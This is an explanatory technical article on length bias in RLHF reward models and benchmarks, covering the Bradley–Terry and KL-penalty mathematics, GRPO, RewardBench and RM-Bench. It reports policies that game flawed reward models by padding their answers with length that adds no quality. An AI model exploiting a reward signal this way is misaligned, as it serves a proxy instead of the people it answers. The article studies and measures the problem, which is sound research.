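# Length bias in reward-model benchmarks and in length-controlled evaluation

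## Reward models, preference data and the pull towards longer answers

A reward model, usually an adapted language model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to express how good the answer is. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, such as explaining a tax rule or drafting a difficult email. The whole technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy".

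Reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores, sometimes even when the extra words add nothing. Length bias is the part of a score or preference that depends on an answer's length rather than its quality. A policy trained on biased scores learns to write longer answers. The automated judges and human voters who later rate the policy often prefer longer answers too, so the bias can be hard to detect from their ratings.

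### From preference labels to a score

Reward models are trained on comparisons, in which a labeller reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The winner becomes the "chosen" answer and the loser the "rejected" one. "Chosen" only means that the labeller judged it better than the other answer, and both may be wrong.

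Either a person or an AI model can label preference data. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more and one AI preference at less than a cent. Most of the popular public datasets for DPO, a common training method discussed below, now consist of AI judgements.

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison:

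P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a reward model gives answer A a reward of 2.0 and answer B a reward of 1.0, the reward margin, r(A) − r(B), is 1.0. Since σ(1.0) is about 0.73, the predicted probability that a labeller picks A is about 73%. A margin of 3.0 would raise it to about 95%, and a margin of zero would make it 50%.

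Fitting the reward model adjusts its weights to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. Each pair contributes a loss of −log σ(margin), where the margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin add almost nothing to the loss.

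The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit the data exactly as well as 2.0 and 1.0. The added constant can also vary from one prompt to the next. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states this as a limit on what preference data can ever reveal. A reward of 2.0 therefore has meaning only relative to the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

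### Three uses of the reward

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy itself doesn't change. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers, the procedure becomes rejection sampling.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Without a restraint, the policy can start producing kinds of text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual remedy in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The policy is trained to maximise the average reward minus a penalty,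 which is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A smaller β lets the policy move further.

For a single answer, the KL penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. With β at 0.1, an answer that the policy writes ten times as often as the starting model did loses about 0.23 of reward. If the answer's length alone adds 0.5, the penalty is too small to cancel the gain.

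Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected answers, without reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and β again controls how far the policy may move. In the original form of DPO, people label the pairs and there is no separate reward model, but in practice a reward model often does the labelling. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), for instance, Huang, Qiu and colleagues generated five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions and used reward scores to label the preference pairs for DPO. Any length bias in the scores then carries over into the training data, and the policy learns it.

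### How length gets into the labels

According to Lambert, longer answers win because they feel more thorough, helpful and even trustworthy to someone reading quickly. Not every reader reacts this way, but a reward model fits the average of many labellers. The French government's public site for comparing chatbots, *compar:IA*, collects votes from ordinary users. The paper describing it, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some users may not read both answers before voting and may go by length, tone or formatting instead.

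The length gap between preferred and rejected answers varies considerably across datasets. It is slight in the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), where chosen answers average about 956 characters and rejected ones 940. In the clinical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning answers are systematically longer than losing ones but no better on the qualities relevant to patient safety.

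Replacing people with a judge model, a language model that is asked which of two answers is better, doesn't remove the bias towards longer answers and may add to it. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, isolates the pairs that human annotators called a tie but the judge did not. The judge picked the longer answer in 68.7% of these pairs, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. This measures the bias fairly cleanly, because the humans saw no overall difference in quality between the answers. But the bias isn't universal. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than humans did, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about 2 points less than humans did.

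Preference labels that favour longer outputs can be correct. In the original human comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), which paired outputs of deliberately different quality, the longer output was the better one in 99.3% of pairs. Neither a person nor a training algorithm can determine from such data whether a labeller who picks the longer text is rewarding quality or length.

Reward models readily learn to use length because it is easy to compute. If a reward model's only input is which of two answers is longer, and the longer answer wins 60% of the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model gives the longer answer a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, on every pair. This reduces the loss without any knowledge of the subject, whereas judging factual accuracy requires different knowledge for almost every prompt.

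### The 2023 experiments on length and RLHF

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the pull towards longer answers on three datasets with different kinds of label. WebGPT has 19,600 human-labelled comparisons of long answers to general questions. From Stack, they used 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on StackExchange, with upvotes determining which answer was preferred. RLCD has 40,000 synthetic pairs of dialogue replies, produced by prompting a model for a good and a bad version. For each dataset they trained a reward model and then a policy with PPO, starting from versions of Llama-7B, a small open model of the time. Lengths below are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process and generate.

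| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the trained reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, among answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer length before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
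| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Of the three datasets, WebGPT has the labels that favour length least, but its reward model favours length most. The strength of a reward model's length bias therefore doesn't depend only on the bias in its data. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the margin the reward model gave each training pair over several rounds of training. Most margins stayed near zero, which means the model learned little from those pairs. In the pairs with large positive margins, the labeller had overwhelmingly preferred the longer answer. When the model strongly favoured the answer the labeller had rejected, that answer was usually the longer one. The model seems to have learned much of what it did from a minority of easy examples in which the longer answer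 was preferred.

The row on reward gain comes from sorting answers into length bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the policy's average reward before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 between answers of similar length, so nearly all of the improvement came from answers moving into longer bins. Length seems to account for less of the gain on Stack, partly because its starting answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

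In one experiment, the researchers replaced the learned reward model with a reward that depended only on length. This reward, 1 − |length/L − 1|, peaks when the answer reaches a target of L tokens (156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack, 120 for RLCD). The resulting policies beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on human or synthetic preferences.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their win rates came from simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may also favour length. That bias could explain why the policies trained only for length did well, but a control experiment suggests it is not the full explanation. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those from length-only training. Removing the KL penalty from training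 also lowered win rates on those two datasets, to 53% and 51%. The researchers guess that the penalty rules out easy ways to add length, such as repetition, and so pushes the policy towards more descriptive text. If they are right, some of the gain was real, but little of it was due to the learned reward model.

They also tried to break the link between length and reward. Changes to the PPO stage, including a KL penalty three times as strong, often produced shorter answers than standard training, but these were still longer than the starting model's. Changes to the preference data had larger but uneven effects. Balancing the pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones reduced the WebGPT reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation with length, which stayed at 0.62. Balancing worked on Stack, where the new policy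 wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and beat the standard PPO policy 57% of the time. A reward model can therefore learn features other than length if the preference data contain other features it is able to learn.

These were 7-billion-parameter models, and the reward models were weak by later standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But Lamparth and colleagues still describe the correlation between reward and length, and wordiness in the trained policies, as a recurring problem under both RLHF and DPO.

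### Benchmarks and leaderboards

Public rankings come from two kinds of test: reward-model benchmarks, which test the scorer, and chatbot leaderboards, which test the policy. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) presented RewardBench as the first reward-model benchmark. Each item is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer, and the reward model gets a point if it scores the chosen answer higher. The result is its ordinal accuracy, which is 50% for random scoring. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, a judge model compares each chatbot's answers with a baseline's, and the win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the chatbot's answer. On the Arena leaderboard, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between two answers and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings.

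A length preference affects reward-model benchmarks and leaderboards differently. On a benchmark, unless the quality gap is large enough to settle the order anyway, a bonus for length raises the reward model's score when the chosen answer is longer and lowers it when the chosen answer is shorter. On a leaderboard, the judge or voter has the preference, and a policy that has learned to write long answers benefits directly. By early 2024, papers were reporting AlpacaEval results in which models of 7 billion parameters outscored GPT-4, which Lambert considers implausible for any broad comparison of the two. He lists length bias among the usual symptoms of such tuning, and it is common enough that AlpacaEval and another automated benchmark, WildBench, both added corrections for length.

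## Why accuracy can stay high while reward values are distorted

On a reward-model benchmark of n items, each with a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻,

ordinal accuracy = (number of items with r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)) / n.

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin between the chosen answer's reward and the rejected answer's. A correct ranking counts the same whether the margin is 0.01 or 10, and the size of a mistake doesn't matter either. If an item has several rejected answers, the chosen one has to outscore all of them.

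Very different reward models can have identical accuracy. Applying a strictly increasing function f, meaning that f(a) > f(b) whenever a > b, to every reward preserves the order of the answers, so accuracy stays the same on every test set. For example, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for three answers could become 10, 20 and 30, or 1, 2 and 300. The function could even differ from prompt to prompt, because the benchmark only compares answers to the same prompt.

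### How the KL penalty turns rewards into probabilities

Training with a KL penalty does depend on the numbers. With β again setting the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy has an exact formula, which Lamparth and colleagues take as their starting point:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model writes answer y to prompt x, π*(y|x) is the probability under the best possible policy, and ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor that makes the probabilities sum to 1". At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the result, so the reward minus the penalty, r(x, y) − β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), must be the same for every answer to the prompt. Rearranging this gives the formula.

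For two answers A and B to one prompt, the constant cancels:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(margin/β). With β at 0.5, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7, a margin of 2 by about 55, and a margin of 4 by about 3,000. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt has no effect, but multiplying every reward by c is equivalent to dividing β by c.

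Suppose the starting model writes three answers equally often and β is 1. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 lead to probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Rewards of 10, 20 and 30 put more than 99.99% of the probability on the third answer. Both reward models rank the answers in the same order, so they get the same score on any measure of accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this in a corollary on reward rescaling (Corollary A.6). They reduce an answer to three numbers, which can be thought of as its length, expressed confidence and quality. The true reward is the third number alone, while the reward model adds up all three. The starting policy draws the numbers from a bell-shaped distribution in which length and quality may be correlated. Multiplying the reward model's output by a positive constant c doesn't change any benchmark score that depends only on the order of the rewards,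 even if the benchmark has access to the true reward. But it does change the average true reward of the optimal policy, which is c(1 + ρ)/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and quality under the starting policy. With ρ at −0.5 and β at 1, the average true reward is 0.5 when c is 1 and 1.0 when c is 2.

The corollary shows that accuracy does not determine the outcome of training. It does not show that larger rewards do harm, because the true reward rises with c in this construction. Larger rewards would do harm if the reward model were worse. If it weighted length three times as heavily as quality, the average true reward would be c(1 + 3ρ)/β, which is −0.5c/β for the same correlation, and scaling the rewards up would make the policy's answers steadily worse.

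Subtracting a length term from a reward also changes how widely the rewards spread. The spread usually shrinks, but it can grow if longer answers tend to do worse on the other features, because the length term was then partly cancelling those features out. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which removing the length term raises the variance of the rewards from 1.25 to 2. This increases the standard deviation by 26%, which has the same effect as cutting β by about a fifth. Any resulting change in the policy's behaviour then comes partly from the missing length bonus and partly from stronger optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues recommend publishing the scale of the rewards before and after any such correction.

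### Scale, uneven gaps and wrong order outside the benchmark

A reward model with a perfect benchmark score can still have distorted reward values in three ways. All its rewards may be too large or too small by a common factor. It may rank answers correctly but space their rewards unevenly, so that a slightly better answer gets a much higher reward. Or it may rank answers incorrectly, but only in pairs that the benchmark doesn't contain. Most benchmarks have no tied pairs, so this last case includes giving different rewards to two equally good answers.

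A length bonus can make the gaps between rewards uneven and rank responses in the wrong order. Multiplying all rewards by a common factor doesn't introduce a length bias, but it determines how much a length bonus counts relative to the KL penalty.

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that multiplying a reward model by a positive constant leaves the selected answer unchanged, and the same is true of any other strictly increasing transformation. Errors in the order matter only if they change which answer ranks first. If the reward model swaps the fifth-best and sixth-best answers, the user still gets the same answer.

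Other methods, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, standardise rewards within a group. In GRPO, the policy generates several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This cancels any factor that multiplies all the rewards equally, but uneven gaps between rewards remain because standardising preserves the ratio of one gap to another.

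Standardising rewards within a group of answers can also magnify a length bonus. Consider four equally good answers of 500, 600, 700 and 800 characters, and a reward model that adds 0.002 per character. Neighbouring answers differ by only 0.2 in reward. After standardisation their scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same scores they would get if real differences in quality set neighbouring rewards 2 points apart. On such a prompt, training pushes the policy towards length as strongly as it would otherwise push it towards quality. If the answers also vary in quality, the share due to length is smaller. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that GRPO and PPO both use the difference between a reward and a baseline, so a policy can learn from any difference in reward between equally good answers, however the algorithm computes the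 baseline.

| Distortion | Ordinal accuracy | Best-of-N | KL-penalised training | Rewards standardised within a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common factor on all rewards | No effect | No effect | Same as changing β | Cancels out |
| Uneven gaps, correct order | No effect | No effect | Changes how far probabilities move | Changes the relative weight of answers |
| Wrong order outside the benchmark | No effect | Can select the worse answer | Favours the worse answer | Favours the worse answer |

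### A worked example with a length bonus

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus 0.002 points per character. Suppose also that in every benchmark pair, the chosen answer is truly 2 points better than the rejected one, and their lengths differ by less than 600 characters. Length then changes the margin between their scores by less than 1.2 points in either direction. Every margin is therefore between 0.8 and 3.2 points, so the chosen answer always scores higher and the reward model's accuracy is 100%.

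Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is 1,000 characters longer and gets 2 more points solely for its length. If the starting policy wrote the two equally often and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(2/0.5), or about 55, which changes the split from 50/50 to about 98/2. The policy now almost always writes the longer answer, with no gain in quality. A larger β weakens the effect, but even at β = 2 the split would still be 73/27.

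A large enough difference in length reverses the ranking. A wrong answer that is 2 points worse in quality but 1,500 characters longer gains 3 points for length, so it outscores the right answer by 1 point. Best-of-N would pick it over the right answer, and KL-penalised training at β = 0.5 would shift a 50/50 choice between them to 88/12 in favour of the wrong answer. The ranking reverses at a difference of 1,000 characters, but no pair in the benchmark differs by more than 600.

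The bonus also affects pairs that the reward model gets right, even though these still earn a full point on the benchmark. If the correct answer is almost 600 characters shorter than the incorrect one, the margin falls from 2 to about 0.8, and the policy trained from a 50/50 start would write the correct answer 83% of the time instead of 98%.

The bonus on these pairs raises the policy's average length. If the lengths of equally good answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300 characters, the optimal policy's average length rises by the variance times the per-character bonus, divided by β. That is 90,000 × 0.002 / 0.5, or 360 characters.

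The example is simplified. In real reward models, the value of an extra character probably varies with the prompt and the length already reached, and training may not reach the optimal policy that the formula describes. The effect of a length bonus depends on its size relative to β and to real differences in quality, and accuracy doesn't measure any of these.

### Equally good answers with different rewards

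Studies have measured each kind of distortion in real reward models, but the three discussed below examine reward values in general and do not isolate length.

Viswanathan and colleagues split a reward model's performance into two probabilities. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better answer gets the higher reward. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers get equal rewards, and oversensitivity is one minus specificity. Since a reward model rarely gives two answers identical rewards, both measures ignore differences of ε or less, where ε is a chosen tolerance. On a benchmark without tied pairs, ordinal accuracy is discriminative ability at a tolerance of zero, and specificity does not affect it.

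They also show mathematically how far discriminative ability and specificity can diverge. Suppose quality comes in whole steps, and the reward is proportional to quality plus an error that is always smaller than half a step. No error can reverse the order of a better and a worse answer, so discriminative ability is perfect at ε = 0. But if the errors are spread evenly over their range, specificity is only ε(2 − ε), with ε measured in steps. At a tolerance of a tenth of a step, that is 19%. The error need not be random, and can be any feature of the answer that a policy could learn to produce. The length bonus in the worked example meets the half-step condition if all answers to a prompt have lengths within a range of 1,000 characters.

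One example in the paper uses the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the eight candidate answers are correct, because the tournament has singles and doubles titles. Skywork V1, a well-known reward model, gives two of the correct answers very different rewards, −1.3 for Novak Djokovic (men's singles) and −19.3 for Robert Farah (men's doubles). Jack Sock, who didn't win a title that year, gets −18.8, slightly more than Farah. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25%. A second model, ArmoRM, whose rewards are on a much smaller scale, reaches 58.3% and 18.7% with a tolerance of 0.008. The candidates are all names, so length can explain little of these differences in reward, though fame might explain more.

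Eight answers to one question are weak evidence, but the pattern also holds on the tied items of RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark that includes some prompts with several correct answers. Viswanathan and colleagues rescaled the rewards for each of these prompts and set the tolerance at 10% of their spread. They then tested a remedy called "reward clustering". The reward model scores each answer several times, with a small random part of its network switched off each time, to estimate how uncertain each reward is. The method then clusters answers whose rewards are probably close and gives every answer in a cluster the same whole-number reward.

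| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Specificity, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

All four models nearly always score a right answer above a wrong one, but each also gives noticeably different rewards to more than half of the answer pairs that should score equally. The specificity figures may somewhat understate the models' performance, because the calculation treats all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad, though some may be worse than others.

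Clustering also shows that an ordinal measure can penalise a reward model for ignoring small gaps. The benchmark's own accuracy measure for these items requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one, so an item fails if any right answer shares a cluster with a wrong one. This is why clustering lowers Skywork V1's accuracy from 99.0% to 74.5%, even though it raises the average of discriminative ability and specificity from 70.8% to 74.9%.

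### The size of the mistakes

Accuracy also doesn't measure how badly a reward model gets a pair wrong. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, measured this with the error margin, which is the reward of the rejected answer minus the reward of the chosen one in pairs the model orders incorrectly. They trained two reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rate on a seven-level scale how much better one answer is than the other. One was a standard Bradley–Terry model trained only on which answer won. The other used ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories, to learn thresholds that divide the range of reward margins into bands, one for each level, so that a "slightly better" answer should win by a small margin and a "significantly better" one by a large margin.

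On RewardBench, the standard model misordered 433 pairs and the ordinal model 282. Their error margins differed much more. The standard model's margins averaged 3.827 and reached about 20, while the ordinal model's averaged 0.501 and never exceeded about 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the severity of errors fell by 87%.

That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because the two models may use different scales. Ordinal training includes a penalty that keeps the thresholds from growing, and Afsharrad and colleagues show that this limits the rewards as well. Without the penalty, a model that already puts every training pair in the correct band could keep lowering its loss by multiplying all its rewards and thresholds by ever larger numbers. The standard model has no thresholds to limit its rewards in this way. Dividing all of its rewards by 8 would reduce its average error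 margin to 0.48 and its largest errors to about 2.5, almost exactly the ordinal model's figures, without changing any of its 433 mistakes. A fairer comparison would divide each model's error margins by its typical margin on pairs it gets right. The lower number of errors doesn't have this problem, because a change of scale can't affect it.

Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence of uneven gaps. Afsharrad and colleagues froze three reward models trained with simpler ways of using the strength labels, then fitted thresholds to their reward margins. Fitted thresholds adapt to any scale, so a common scaling factor can't explain poor results here. On 448 test pairs, the best of the three predicted the strength of the preference to within one level 48.7% of the time. The model that had learned rewards and thresholds together did so 72.5% of the time. At least in the frozen models,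 the size of a margin was a rather poor guide to how strongly the annotator preferred the answer. The experiment didn't measure whether length caused any of the mismatch.

### Confidence and how often it is justified

The Bradley–Terry formula converts each reward margin into a predicted probability, so comparing these predictions with labellers' choices tests whether the margins are the right size. This is probability calibration, which is different from subtracting a length term from the reward, though people call both "calibration".

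The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. The tester sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability and, for each bin, takes the difference between the average stated probability and the share of predictions that came true. If a model's average confidence in a bin is 90% and 80% of those predictions are right, the difference is 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, and is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

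*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measures the expected calibration error of reward models on RewardBench 2, where most items have four candidate answers. It converts the four rewards into probabilities of being the best answer by dividing the exponential of each reward by the sum of the four exponentials. Rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the first answer a 61% chance of being best. Doubling them to 4, 2, 0 and 0 raises that to 85%. Scaling all the rewards by a common factor like this doesn't change the ranking or the accuracy, but it can change the expected calibration error a lot.

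Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate. The correlation between calibration and overall benchmark score was strong but imperfect, so an accurate reward model may still have badly scaled rewards. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two areas a tiny slip can make an answer completely wrong, so a model's confidence is a weaker sign of correctness. They leave the effect of poor calibration on language model training to future work.

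Good probability calibration doesn't rule out length bias. The length-only reward model from the previous section ignores quality and gives the longer answer a margin of 0.41 because longer answers win 60% of the time. Its calibration error is zero. Calibration on a benchmark also covers only the kinds of pairs in that benchmark. A model could be well calibrated on pairs of similar length and still rank the wrong answer first when one answer is much longer.

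### Whether rewards have a true size

Calling reward values distorted seems to assume that they have a correct size, which preference data may not determine. Sriraman and Block write that if comparisons are the only source of information about rewards, it is "not clear that there is any meaningful ground-truth numerical reward function" beyond the order of the answers.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns a 73% preference into a margin of 1 and a 95% preference into a margin of 3, but those numbers depend on the formula's logistic curve. With the equally reasonable cumulative normal curve, the second margin would be 2.7 times the first instead of three times. Many datasets also have only one label per pair, so nobody knows whether 73% or 95% of labellers would have agreed. A 60/40 split may mean that one answer is slightly better, or that labellers want different things.

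Richer labels help to some extent. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticises Bradley–Terry rewards for being purely relative, which makes it hard to set a threshold for a good enough answer. It adds labels that rate individual answers as good, normal or bad. The seven-level labels in HelpSteer2 add similar information. Both kinds of label put answers into ordered categories but still don't provide a unit of quality.

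The objection undermines the worked example's claim that a correct answer should get 98% of the probability rather than 83%, because that claim depends on how large a quality gap of 2 points really is. The other two problems can be identified without a true numerical reward. Moving from a 50/50 choice to 98/2 is wrong as long as the two answers are equally good, and scoring a wrong answer above a right one is a mistake whatever the size of the gap.

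Sriraman and Block judge a policy by its win rate instead of by numerical rewards. Their measure of a reward model's error also depends only on how it ranks answers. For two random answers from the starting policy, the measure counts a full error if the reward model reverses their true order and half an error if it breaks a true tie. They prove that if this error is small, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is an optimal way to achieve a high win rate. They also prove that, even if a true numerical reward exists, a small error guarantees nothing about its average.

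So for best-of-N, an ordinal measure can be enough, provided it covers the answers the policy writes. The reward model in the worked example has no errors on its benchmark, but by Sriraman and Block's measure it would have half an error for every pair of equally good answers that differ in length. Training with a KL penalty needs a further check, because it turns reward margins into probabilities whether or not the size of those margins is meaningful. One simple check is to measure how much training lengthens the policy's answers on prompts where extra length isn't useful.

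## How benchmark test pairs handle length

A benchmark item can reveal a length bonus only if its two answers differ in length, and it matters which answer is longer. If a reward model adds b points per character, the margin on an item is

margin = quality gap + b × (length of chosen answer − length of rejected answer).

A positive b therefore raises accuracy on items where the chosen answer is longer and lowers it on items where the chosen answer is shorter. What we can learn about length bias from a benchmark's accuracy scores depends on its mix of these items, and benchmark designers have chosen very different mixes.

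### RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues assembled the 2,985 items of RewardBench in 2024, mostly by pairing answers from existing test sets and checking the pairs by hand. The items form four subsets.

| Subset | Items | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger chatbot, or highly rated | From a weaker chatbot, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Often a fluent answer to a slightly different instruction |
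| Safety | 740 | Refusal of a harmful request (490 items) or help with a harmless one that sounds alarming (250 items) | Harmful help or a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code (984 items) or a reference solution in mathematics (447 items) | Code with a bug or a wrong solution written by a model |

A subset's score is its accuracy, except that Reasoning gives code and mathematics equal weight. The original leaderboard also included a fifth part, made up of older preference test sets, which counted half as much as each of the others. ArmoRM had the highest total in the 2024 paper, 89.0.

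Singhal and colleagues had already reported length bias in reward models, so Lambert and colleagues aimed for chosen answers that were about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. One group of 95 chat items pairs Llama 2 Chat 70B with the much weaker Guanaco 13B because their answers have almost the same average length (1,790 and 1,774 characters). More than ten reward models got over 90% of these items right, so they could recognise the better answer without much help from length. But lengths can still differ within a pair. Where one answer is much longer, a reward model's preference for length can cause a mistake or hide one, and the two effects may cancel in the group's accuracy.

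### The pick-the-shorter rule

Huang and colleagues report that a reward model that ignored content and always picked the shorter answer would score 60% on RewardBench overall and 90% on Chat Hard. ArmoRM, the overall leader in 2024, scored only 76.8% on Chat Hard. Always picking the longer answer would score about 40% overall and 10% on Chat Hard, not counting pairs of equal length.

Since the rule does so well on Chat Hard, its accuracy on the other three subsets must average close to chance. That average would be 50% if the 60% is a plain average of the four subset scores, or about 55% if every item counts equally. The rule's accuracy can still vary within a subset. A refusal is usually shorter than a full answer, so the rule probably does well on Safety's harmful requests and badly on its harmless ones. Length matters little in the code items, where the correct and buggy versions often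 differ by only one or two tokens.

The imbalance in Chat Hard makes the subset sensitive to one kind of length bias and blind to the other. Suppose the chosen answer is 1 point better and 400 characters shorter than the rejected one:

- A reward model that adds 0.003 points per character gives a margin of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and gets the item wrong.
- A reward model with no length bias gives a margin of 1 and gets it right.
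- A reward model that subtracts 0.003 points per character gives a margin of 2.2 and also gets it right.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model is unbiased or favours short answers. When the better answer is shorter and neither kind of model can tell which is better, the unbiased model has to guess, while the one that favours short answers gets the item right. A preference for short answers can therefore raise a Chat Hard score, and a length correction that goes too far and creates this preference may look like an improvement.

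A low score on Chat Hard is weak evidence of a preference for long answers, because the items are difficult for other reasons too. Starling-RM-34B, a reward model from the 2024 leaderboard, got 91% of the ordinary instruction-following items right. On the 134 items where the rejected answer responds to a closely related instruction, it got only 31.3%, well below chance. A preference for long answers could produce this pattern, but so could a failure to detect that the rejected answer doesn't match the prompt.

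A high overall score also doesn't rule out a preference for long answers. Chat Hard makes up a quarter of the four-subset average, so a 20-point drop on it lowers the overall score by 5 points. Huang and colleagues found a strong length bias in eight of the ten Bradley–Terry reward models that ranked highest on the RewardBench leaderboard in August 2024.

### The same answer at three lengths

RewardBench often pairs an answer from a strong chatbot with one from a weak chatbot, so a reward model can do well by recognising the strong chatbot's style. To prevent this, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same model, GPT-4o, to write both the right and the wrong answer to most prompts, then varies the length and formatting of each.

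The paper's opening example shows why. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got a reward of 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the explanation wrong, but the reward fell only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its reward to 4.66, higher than that of the correct explanation.

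The benchmark has over 1,300 prompts in four domains. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then inserted a factual error, prompted with 23 examples of corrupted sentences. Human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and used answer keys or software tests to select a right one and a wrong one. The safety items resemble RewardBench's, and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

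By default, GPT-4o writes long answers with headings, lists and bold text, which it produces using a simple markup language called Markdown. Liu and colleagues had it rewrite each answer without the Markdown and then summarise the plain version. This gave three right and three wrong answers to each prompt, or nine possible pairs:

| Right answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, with Markdown |
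|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The right answer has more detail or formatting than the wrong one in the three easy cells, and less in the three hard cells. Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each the average of three cells. If neither length nor formatting affected the rewards, the three accuracies would be about the same.

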